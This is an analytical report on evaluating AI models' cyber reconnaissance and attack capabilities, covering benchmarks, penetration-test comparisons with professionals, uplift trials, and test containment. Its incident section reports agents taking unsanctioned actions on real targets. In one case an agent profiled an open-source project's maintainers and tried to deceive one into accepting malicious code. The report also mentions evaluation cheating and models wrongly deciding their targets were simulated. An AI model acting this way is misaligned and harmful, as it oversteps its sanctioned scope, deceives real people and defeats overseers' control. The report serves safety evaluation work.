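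The environments have complete websites, login pages and internal wikis, some of which leak information that the model can find only by searching systematically. Simulated employees answer messages, and their caution varies with their role. In some scenarios the model must pick out login details from recordings of simulated meetings. The model can therefore do reconnaissance on people as well as machines, which is unusual for a benchmark.

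Irregular defines three levels of test:

| Level | What the model has to do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry out one action | No need to plan or adapt |
| Path | Follow one branch of an attack tree | Covers only part of an operation |
| Campaign | Complete a whole attack with several possible routes | Hard to design, with a risk of contamination |

Irregular keeps the scenarios private and builds their networks from scratch. This should prevent a model from repeating known solutions, although its training data may include news reports about the original incident. The general course of the attack could then give the model a hint, even with new names and a new network.

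Published results mostly show how often a model completes a whole scenario. jc-aiwiki, a site of research notes, lists these scores in its summary of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from June 2026:

| Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol later solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28 per cent. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, the model succeeded about 44 per cent of the time on the seven it solved (0.28 × 11 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.44). Irregular judged that the model performs "competent reconnaissance" but is unreliable at completing many kinds of operation from start to finish. There is no separate reconnaissance score to support the claim of competence.

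Irregular has since added a benchmark with real targets. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes tests on phones, databases and other products that keep their normal defences and have no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Public information can help with a real product in a way it can't with an invented one. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked through a product's source code and noticed a fix that its developers had made 55 minutes before the test began. The version under test still had the flaw. Finding the fix was retrieval, but of a fact about software that anyone can install. An intruder targeting Quillmere would need facts such as who uses the software and who maintains it, and FrontierCyber does not test whether a model can find them.

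### The UK's simulated corporate network

AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. The network has four sections and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

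Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher scores, including one for a newer version of Mythos Preview. In the summer, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026).

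| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 22 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 2 | Not given |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | Not given |
| July–August | Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| July–August | Two most reliable models | 6 and 7 | 28.5 for the leading US models |

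Each model had only ten attempts, so the April scores of 3 and 2 don't show which was better. The improvement over the year is clearer, because no model had completed the attack before April and at least five had by August.

AISI says that its ranges begin after the attacker has gained access, so they don't cover the whole of reconnaissance. The agent has no passwords at the start, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes, but it can already reach the company's machines. Descriptions of the range can suggest fuller coverage, since AISI says the attack runs from "initial reconnaissance" to control of the network, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives initial reconnaissance as the first milestone.

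The test therefore covers only internal reconnaissance. An agent can complete all 32 steps without finding out who works at the company, which suppliers it uses or what its job advertisements mention.

The range also has no active defenders, and an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms, so there's no reason to prefer quiet research to noisy probing. CAISI adds that the network contains an intentional attack path. An agent can therefore assume that a useful clue exists, whereas someone studying a real company may spend days on facts that lead nowhere.

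Some tests include defences. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, had models attack a defended network and scored them from the network's own logs, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. This test also began with initial access, so it made the later stages more realistic but didn't add any research from outside the network.

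### Why a final score hides reconnaissance

An attack usually succeeds only if the attacker finds the right information and then uses it. In a simplified attack with one stage of each kind, the chance of completing it is:

P(complete) = P(finds the information) × P(completes the rest, given the information)

Very different models can end up with the same score:

| | Finds the information | Completes the rest | Completes the attack |
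|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 33% | About 30% |
| Model B | 33% | 90% | About 30% |

Both models would complete about 3 attacks in 10. But an experienced intruder who wanted only reconnaissance help would find Model A nearly three times as reliable. In a real range the two are even harder to separate, because an agent has to repeat its reconnaissance each time it reaches a new machine.

Counting steps is more informative than counting complete attacks, but it doesn't show why an agent stopped. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly less computation than any other model, then stalled around step 11. AISI notes that such records can't show whether a model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's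 simulated industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its score revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The agents also had standard security software, which can find machines and services without a language model. If an agent maps the network correctly, the result is partly due to those tools. The published scores include no runs of the same tools without a model, and the 20 hours for a human expert is an estimate, so the range has no measured baseline for reconnaissance.

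A large token budget can hide poor judgement too. AISI let agents process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the best models were still improving at that limit. An agent that tries every possibility may eventually find the same fact as one that knows where to look, after using many more tokens. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches a goal by a shortcut the designers did not intend may get credit for reconnaissance it never did.

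David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, thinks existing tests cover only basic abilities. Armadin's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, but Slater told Axios that the field is "very far away" from measuring danger in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

### Scoring reconnaissance separately

A tester could instead break an attack into steps and record which skills each step needs, as Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes. Before testing any model, the designers rate each step for five skills, including intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, and rate the attack as a whole for planning.

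The reconnaissance rating combines three judgements: how many places the attacker must search, how hard the information is to find, and how hard it is to use. The first score is 0 if the task already supplies the target information. It rises when the attacker must combine several kinds of source, and reaches 10 for a target that actively works against reconnaissance.

A step's overall difficulty combines its skill ratings, c₁ to cₙ, as follows:

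Step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

The hardest skill largely determines a step's score. A step rated 6 for reconnaissance, 2 for avoiding detection and 0 for the other three skills scores ln(e⁶ + e² + 3 − 4), or about 6.0. Swapping the 6 and the 2 gives the same score, although the step would then need much less reconnaissance. Irregular recommends publishing the separate ratings for this reason.

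SOLVE+ is an early version, and its published example gives a difficulty rating for an attack but no model results. The ratings are expert judgements about what people find hard, which may not match what models find hard.

Irregular suggests that the scores could be used to estimate uplift, since a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user expert-level ability. But this compares the user's results with what they could do without any tools, and a free scanning program might make the step easy without a model.

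## What happened when models were tested on real organisations that had agreed?

AI agents found real weaknesses in the computer systems of consenting organisations in three exercises, one at a university, one across nine UK government bodies and one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the university test, the best agent scored higher than nine of the ten security professionals. However, all three exercises counted these weaknesses rather than facts about the organisations, so they are only indirect evidence about reconnaissance.

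### Ten professionals and an agent on a university network

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents on the computer science networks of a large research university, which contain about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours to work over four days.

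Lin and colleagues built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models and a separate component checks what they find. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and another combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each weakness earned points for how hard it was to find, how hard it was to exploit and how serious it was. Participants who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it received a small penalty in place of the exploitation points:

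Score if exploited = detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty + severity

Score if only confirmed = detection difficulty − 0.2 × exploitation difficulty + severity

The table shows the top four agents and two others. The complexity score combines the detection and exploitation terms. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent.

| Place (of 15) | Participant | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
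|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

The second-placed agent had nine valid findings. Of the ten professionals' 71 reports, 69 (97 per cent) were valid, compared with 15 of 22 (68 per cent) from the two versions of ARTEMIS. These percentages are close to precision, except that duplicate reports also count as failures.

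Nobody knows how many weaknesses the network contained, so the study can't measure recall, the share of them that each searcher found. The professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, most of which only one or two people reported. When searchers overlap this little, many more weaknesses usually remain to be found. If each report describes one weakness, the agent's nine were at most 18 per cent of the total (9/49), and the 13 that two of the professionals found were at most 27 per cent.

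The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as an average professional. Lin and colleagues compare the professional's rate of about $60 with $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, but the $18 version came seventh.

Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third stalled during early reconnaissance. All of the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better. But the network was easier to attack than usual, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved some actions that its defences would normally have blocked.

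### The winner's head start

The top-ranked professional had done significant research on the university's external systems before the test began. Lin and colleagues note that this familiarity sped up the person's progress. The ten-hour limit didn't include the earlier work, so the ranking may understate how well the agent did against people who started at the same time.

Suppose a person and an agent each get ten hours to study Quillmere Ferries, and the person reports 12 facts while the agent reports 9. If the person already knew 5 of the 12 from reading about the company the week before, the agent found more during the test, with 9 facts compared to the person's 7.

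One person's result isn't enough to establish that the extra reconnaissance led to the win, since someone keen enough to start early may also be more skilled. The lead also depended on the scoring. On severity alone, the winner would have come fourth, behind Professional 4, the agent and Professional 2.

A model can have a head start too, if its training data included pages about the university. The ranking doesn't show whether any of the models had memorised something useful. Lin and colleagues designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying how one strong participant had approached the same network. If that version took part in the ranking, it may also have benefited from that participant's experience of the target.

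A smaller experiment in the same study better shows how much prior information helps an agent. Lin and colleagues picked four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then ran the GPT-5 version again with five levels of hint. The agent found the chosen weakness in 7 of 12 runs with more specific hints, but in only 1 of 8 runs with just background information or the identity of the machine. They conclude that the agent mainly struggled to recognise weaknesses, since it could usually exploit one after it knew what to look for.

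The experiment was very small, with one run for each combination of weakness and hint. The hints also pointed towards a weakness the researchers already knew about, and an intruder's notes on a company's suppliers and staff would rarely be as helpful. Still, the same agent and model did much better with more information about the target, so a difference in skill can't explain the improvement.

In future studies, researchers could reduce the problem by asking participants what they already know about the target organisation and giving everyone the same briefing. Researchers could also question each model about the organisation before the test, with web access turned off.

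### Searches of government code and a test cloud

In the other two exercises, public bodies tried to find and fix their own weaknesses. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly workshops in which teams from nine UK government organisations used AI to search the government's public code. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens.

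The £13,000 in tokens comes to about £32 per finding, but that leaves out the time of the staff who built the tools and checked the results. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre doesn't publish how many were new. If half were, the token cost per new finding would be about £64, and if a tenth were, about £320.

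This is the closest of the three exercises to passive reconnaissance, because anyone can read public code. An outsider with the same models could presumably have produced a similar list of possible weaknesses, but would have had more trouble judging it, since a department's own staff know which weaknesses another system already blocks.

AISI tested its own research platform over two weeks, as UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports. It used a staging environment, which is a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, and this one contained no real data. The testers assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, then tried three methods:

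- **Source-code review:** a model read the platform's private code and reported possible weaknesses.
- **Automated probing:** an agent tried to reach information that an ordinary researcher shouldn't be able to read.
- **Supervised probing:** a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

The models found several serious weaknesses that AISI hadn't known about and has since fixed. One model found the most notable of them for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

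Neither exercise had a comparison group without AI, so they can't measure uplift. A first careful search of any large system tends to find problems, whatever the method. One of the government teams ran ordinary scanning programs and then gave the results to a model, so some of the 407 findings may have come from tools that have existed for years, though the published results don't show how many.

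Both organisations give reasons to think the models added something. The government centre says the models traced weaknesses across several services, which traditional scanners can't do. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed the most notable weakness. These are informed judgements, but a skilled person can also trace a problem across services. Nobody asked a second team to spend the same fortnight looking without AI.

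The university study had a comparison group, but it compared agents with people, so it doesn't measure uplift either. An agent that scores 95 points against a professional's 90 might add a lot to a novice's results and very little to an expert's. Randomised trials are better at distinguishing these cases.

### The time it takes to check findings

Source-code review was the easiest method for UK AISI to start and produced the most reports of serious weaknesses, but it was also the noisiest. An experienced engineer found that many of the weaknesses were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. Sorting through the reports took so much expert time that source-code review became the most labour-intensive of the three methods.

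AISI doesn't publish the number of reports or hours, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose Quillmere's IT manager tries two methods and needs half an hour to check each report.

| | Code review | Agent in a test system |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to set up | 1 | 16 |
| Reports | 80 | 10 |
| Hours to check | 40 | 5 |
| Real weaknesses | 8 | 7 |
| Hours per real weakness | 41/8 ≈ 5.1 | 21/7 = 3.0 |

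Code review finds one more real weakness but takes nearly twice as long in total. A study that measured only the time until the model finished writing would make code review look much faster than the other method.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's agents also produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, and poorly planned searches wasted money on unimportant code. The teams reduced the checking load by using other models to challenge or filter the first model's reports, and a person checked anything important.

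An intruder has an even harder job because they can't ask the engineer who wrote the code. They may have to test a suspected weakness on the live system, where the defender could notice, depending on what tools the defender has. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one correctly identified some of it as unusual.

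### How far the results apply to reconnaissance

Each exercise gave the testers information that an outside intruder would first have to find.

| Exercise | What the testers had at the start | Closest kind of reconnaissance | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University network | Address ranges and a student-level account | Active, both outside and inside the network | Ten professionals |
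| Government code | Public code and staff who knew the services | Passive and external | None |
| AISI cloud | Private code or an ordinary researcher's access | Internal | None |

Participants in the university study received a list of address ranges, so they did not have to work out which machines belonged to the target, one of the harder parts of external reconnaissance. The rules also sensibly banned phishing and other attempts to deceive staff, so participants had little reason to learn who worked there. As a result, the score is almost no guide to how well they could find people, roles or suppliers.

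The scoring also undervalues reconnaissance. Suppose a weakness has a detection difficulty of 2, an exploitation difficulty of 5 and a severity of 5. Someone who finds and exploits it gets 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 points, while someone who only confirms it gets 2 − 1 + 5 = 6. An agent that was excellent at finding openings but poor at exploiting them would therefore get a mediocre score, even though a skilled intruder might find it very useful.

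Many useful facts also earn no points because they aren't weaknesses. Knowing which company runs Quillmere's booking system, for example, could help an intruder choose whom to impersonate, but a model could find every supplier and still score zero.

An organisation that has consented can also help measure recall. Its IT staff could list its main products, suppliers and exposed services before the test, then check each participant's report against the list. The published results of the three exercises don't include such a comparison.

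### Consent and agreed limits

An organisation can permit tests of its own systems, but not of its suppliers, its cloud provider or its employees' personal accounts. Lin and colleagues therefore put everything outside a list of approved networks off limits, including outside vendors. They also banned actions that could interrupt services, destroy data or lock people out of their accounts. The university's policy on reporting weaknesses protected participants who stayed within the rules.

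These limits are harder to draw for reconnaissance because much of what outsiders can learn about an organisation is on other people's websites, and some of it concerns staff who haven't consented. Reading a supplier's public announcement is a fairly minor intrusion, but building a detailed profile of an IT manager is more serious. A test could reduce the harm by asking for job roles without names, or by seeking separate consent from the employees, as Chen and colleagues did with participants in their profiling study.

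Live supervision gives some protection if an agent ignores the limits. During the university test, a researcher watched each agent at all times, and a member of the IT staff watched the network. The observers could stop the agent's program, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. These methods worked independently, so one fault couldn't disable all of them. Lin and colleagues saw no activity outside the agreed scope.

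That is reassuring about those runs, but they used 2025 models under constant observation. AISI's experience in July 2026 shows why a good record with older models can be misleading.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks, so nobody outside the institute should have been involved. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations.

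| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models had no incidents, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a 5 per cent chance of such behaviour in each run would complete 44 runs without an incident about one time in ten (0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10).

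In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. It carried out reconnaissance on the project's maintainers, which nobody had asked it to do, and tried to deceive one of them. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions similar to a capable human attacker's. It had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse, which is common in tests of a model's maximum ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

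The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the 28th, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Relying on a model to recognise that a target is real would be risky. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

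Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testing organisations disclosed other cases on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet during tests meant to be offline. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

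### Realism and containment

The most realistic test of external reconnaissance would give an agent access to the live web, because that is where the information is. That access would also let the agent reach people who haven't agreed to take part. Even if each run had only a 1 per cent chance of an unsanctioned action, 100 independent runs would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

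AISI and Anthropic have both restricted internet access in their tests. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic went further and cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the suspension was to last until the company could guarantee control of its agents.

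Anthropic made this decision after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier security incidents. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, so an agent doing research can cause trouble for a site's owner without breaking into anything.

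Turning off a model's internet access solves the safety problem but makes the measurement considerably less informative. The model can still answer from memory, but testers can't see what it would find by searching, which is the kind of help that attackers have more visibly been getting.

A saved copy of the relevant web pages would be a reasonable compromise. The agent could search and read the copy without sending anything to a real website, and every participant would see the same pages. The testers would need to include plenty of irrelevant and outdated material, or the task would be too easy. They would also have to choose the pages in advance, so an agent with an unusually good idea of where to look might find the page missing.

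Testers can also keep the connection but restrict what an agent can do with it. UK AISI is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such systems can miss things, so they work best alongside firm limits on what the agent can reach. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly.

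Having a person approve each action is slower but gives closer control. AISI used this approach for supervised probing in its cloud exercise. It would suit a study of uplift quite well, since such a study measures how much a person gains from using a model. It would work poorly for testing how many organisations an agent could study by itself, because the person would set the pace.

### Reporting results without helping attackers

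Researchers usually report weaknesses to the organisation privately, give it time to fix them and publish afterwards. Lin and colleagues worked with the university's IT staff throughout, and the university fixed every weakness before publication. The government teams fixed all their critical weaknesses before the case study appeared.

A detailed report still carries some risk after the weaknesses in it are fixed. Lin and colleagues published a list of individual findings with network addresses removed, which helps other researchers check the scores. But a list like this can also reveal which products an organisation uses, and the organisation may keep using them for years after installing a security update. Quillmere, for example, can repair a faulty server in an afternoon, but it can't easily change its booking supplier once a researcher has named the supplier. The findings of a reconnaissance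 study would consist almost entirely of facts like these.

A study could avoid much of this by publishing the share of suppliers, products and exposed services that participants found, averaged over many organisations, without publishing any of the answers. Leaving out an organisation's name alone protects it less, because readers may guess the name from the researchers' location or the type of network. Anthropic withheld the names and some details in its October report, partly because the organisations had asked it to.

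The drawback is that outsiders can't check the marking. An independent reviewer with confidential access could, and AISI and Anthropic have both arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine their incidents. The organisation should still receive the full results, including where each fact came from, so it can take down pages it doesn't need.

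## How much do models help people in controlled trials?

RAND's randomised trial found signs that language models from 2025 helped novices attack computer systems, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this. By April 2026, AI agents could solve the same challenges with almost no human help. Neither result measures reconnaissance against a named organisation, because RAND gave participants their targets.

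### Why random assignment matters

Nobody can observe what people who used a model would have achieved without it, so controlled trials compare them with a randomly assigned group that had no model. Because random assignment should make the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, a difference in results too large to be luck is probably due to the model.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. AI use was associated with large productivity gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less-skilled ones. But because this was a contest rather than a controlled trial, the teams with AI may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI, a problem that adding more teams wouldn't fix.

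Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one student with no hacking experience for almost a year. They compared the student, who used an AI agent, with 29 people who had attempted the same challenges. The study shows in detail how one person learned, but Schachner and Wachter sensibly avoided statistical tests, since one person can't represent novices in general. The comparison group also wasn't a group without AI, because only 31 per cent of its members said they had no experience of using AI in their work.

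Randomised trials have weaknesses too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that people in the control group may use a commercial chatbot at home after a session. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial of laboratory skills that blocked language models on participants' laptops and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional use of AI. Participants also know whether they have a model, which could affect how hard they try.

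### Difference, ratio and time saved

There are three common ways to express uplift:

Difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

Speed ratio = time taken without the model ÷ time taken with it

Suppose 200 people research Quillmere Ferries, half of them with a model, and try to find three facts.

| Fact | Found without model | Found with model | Difference | Ratio | Average time without and with | Speed ratio |
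|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT manager | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 1.1 | 60 and 15 minutes | 4.0 |
| Booking supplier | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 | 60 and 60 minutes | 1.0 |
| Security product | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4.0 | 100 and 90 minutes | 1.1 |

The model seems to help most with finding the booking supplier if the researchers report differences, the security product if they report ratios, and the IT manager if they report speed. An intruder who needs to identify the security product would still fail 92 per cent of the time with the model, but readers would miss this if the headline were "four times more likely to succeed".

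A ratio is hard to interpret without the success rates it compares. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That ratio could describe a rise from 5 to 21 per cent or from 20 to 83 per cent.

Completion time is misleading if researchers only count people who finish. Suppose 2 out of 10 people finish a task without a model, taking two hours each. With a model, two similar people finish in one hour each, and four who would otherwise have failed finish in four hours each. The average among finishers rises from two hours to (2 × 1 + 4 × 4) ÷ 6 = 3 hours, so the model appears to slow people down although it helped all six. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using a measure that includes people who never finished. On that measure, participants with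 models succeeded at one laboratory task about six days sooner than those without.

### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much models help attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave about half of the 157 participants access to AI, and the rest worked without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

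Participants had up to eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains, each of which was a series of questions leading to a complete attack. RAND reported results separately for novices and for participants with more technical experience.

| Result with AI, compared with no AI | Novices | Technical participants |
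|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest attack chain | 18 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Speed among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The completion estimates and speed ratios were generally not statistically significant. The speed ratios also cover only people who finished, so they have the weakness described above. On the two harder chains, almost nobody succeeded with or without AI, so those chains couldn't show much uplift in completion, even if the model helped people get further.

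Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the laboratory. Models did not significantly increase the share of people who completed the whole procedure, but a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

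RAND's summary of the trial gives no separate result for reconnaissance, so it doesn't show whether the early gains came from better reconnaissance. Reconnaissance usually comes first in an attack, but the early gains could also come from basic skills and motivation, which would help against any target.

### How uncertain is an 18-point gain?

An invented trial shows how a gain of this size can fail to reach significance. Suppose 8 of 40 novices (20 per cent) succeed without AI and 15 of 40 (37.5 per cent) succeed with it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is:

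√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40 + 0.375 × 0.625 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.099, or 9.9 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −2 to 37 points, so the result would be compatible with both almost no effect and a very large one. The trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5 per cent threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5 per cent for new claims, which would require about 170 in each group.

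The gap between the gains of RAND's novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two estimates. If both estimates had the standard error in the example, the 13-point gap would have an interval from about −15 to 40 points. RAND's figures are therefore weak evidence that novices gain more. The hacking contest's results pointed the other way, but it did not use random assignment.

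A model may help people even if a trial finds no significant effect. In the laboratory trial, 5.2 per cent of people with models completed the main procedure, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it, though a tenfold increase looks very unlikely.

Large trials can have the opposite problem of detecting effects too small to matter. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the scale's range. An 18-point gain in completion would meet the size requirement, but would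 still have to be statistically significant.

### What changed when agents tried the same challenges

In a follow-up published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding.

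This makes the first trial out of date as a guide to what AI can do. If a novice can get the same results by starting an agent, uplift on the harder challenges would be close to 100 percentage points, because participants in the first trial almost never completed them in up to eight hours, with or without a chatbot.

In the follow-up, however, Sperisen and colleagues ran the agents themselves rather than recruiting new groups of novices with and without access, so it was not a second randomised trial. Their conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks is plausible, but they didn't test it on such people. They acknowledge that some non-technical users may still find the installation daunting.

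People also don't always get a model's best work. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that participants with more AI expertise wrote better prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failures. An agent that needs only a simple instruction should reduce this problem, but measuring the reduction would require a trial with novices.

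The agents' times and costs may also not be fully comparable. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another had already made on the target system, which saved time and money. A fair comparison would restore the system before each attempt.

Trials of people go out of date quickly because they are slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The newest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, and the trial was published nine months later. At the rate AISI estimated, task length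 would have grown almost fourfold in that time, and later models improved faster than that.

### What a reconnaissance trial would score

Neither RAND study asked anyone to research a real, named organisation, so a model's knowledge of a particular company had no opportunity to help.

An experiment on military intelligence is closer to reconnaissance. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 students to research a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria with or without an AI tool. Both groups had the same 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were irrelevant. The AI tool could answer questions, summarise articles and label names and places, while the control group had an ordinary keyword search.

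Participants had 25 minutes to answer factual questions and five more to judge how likely various statements were. Each factual answer had to cite at least one article, so that participants couldn't rely on guesses or what they already knew. The group with AI gave better answers, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts, but it was no more confident in its sources.

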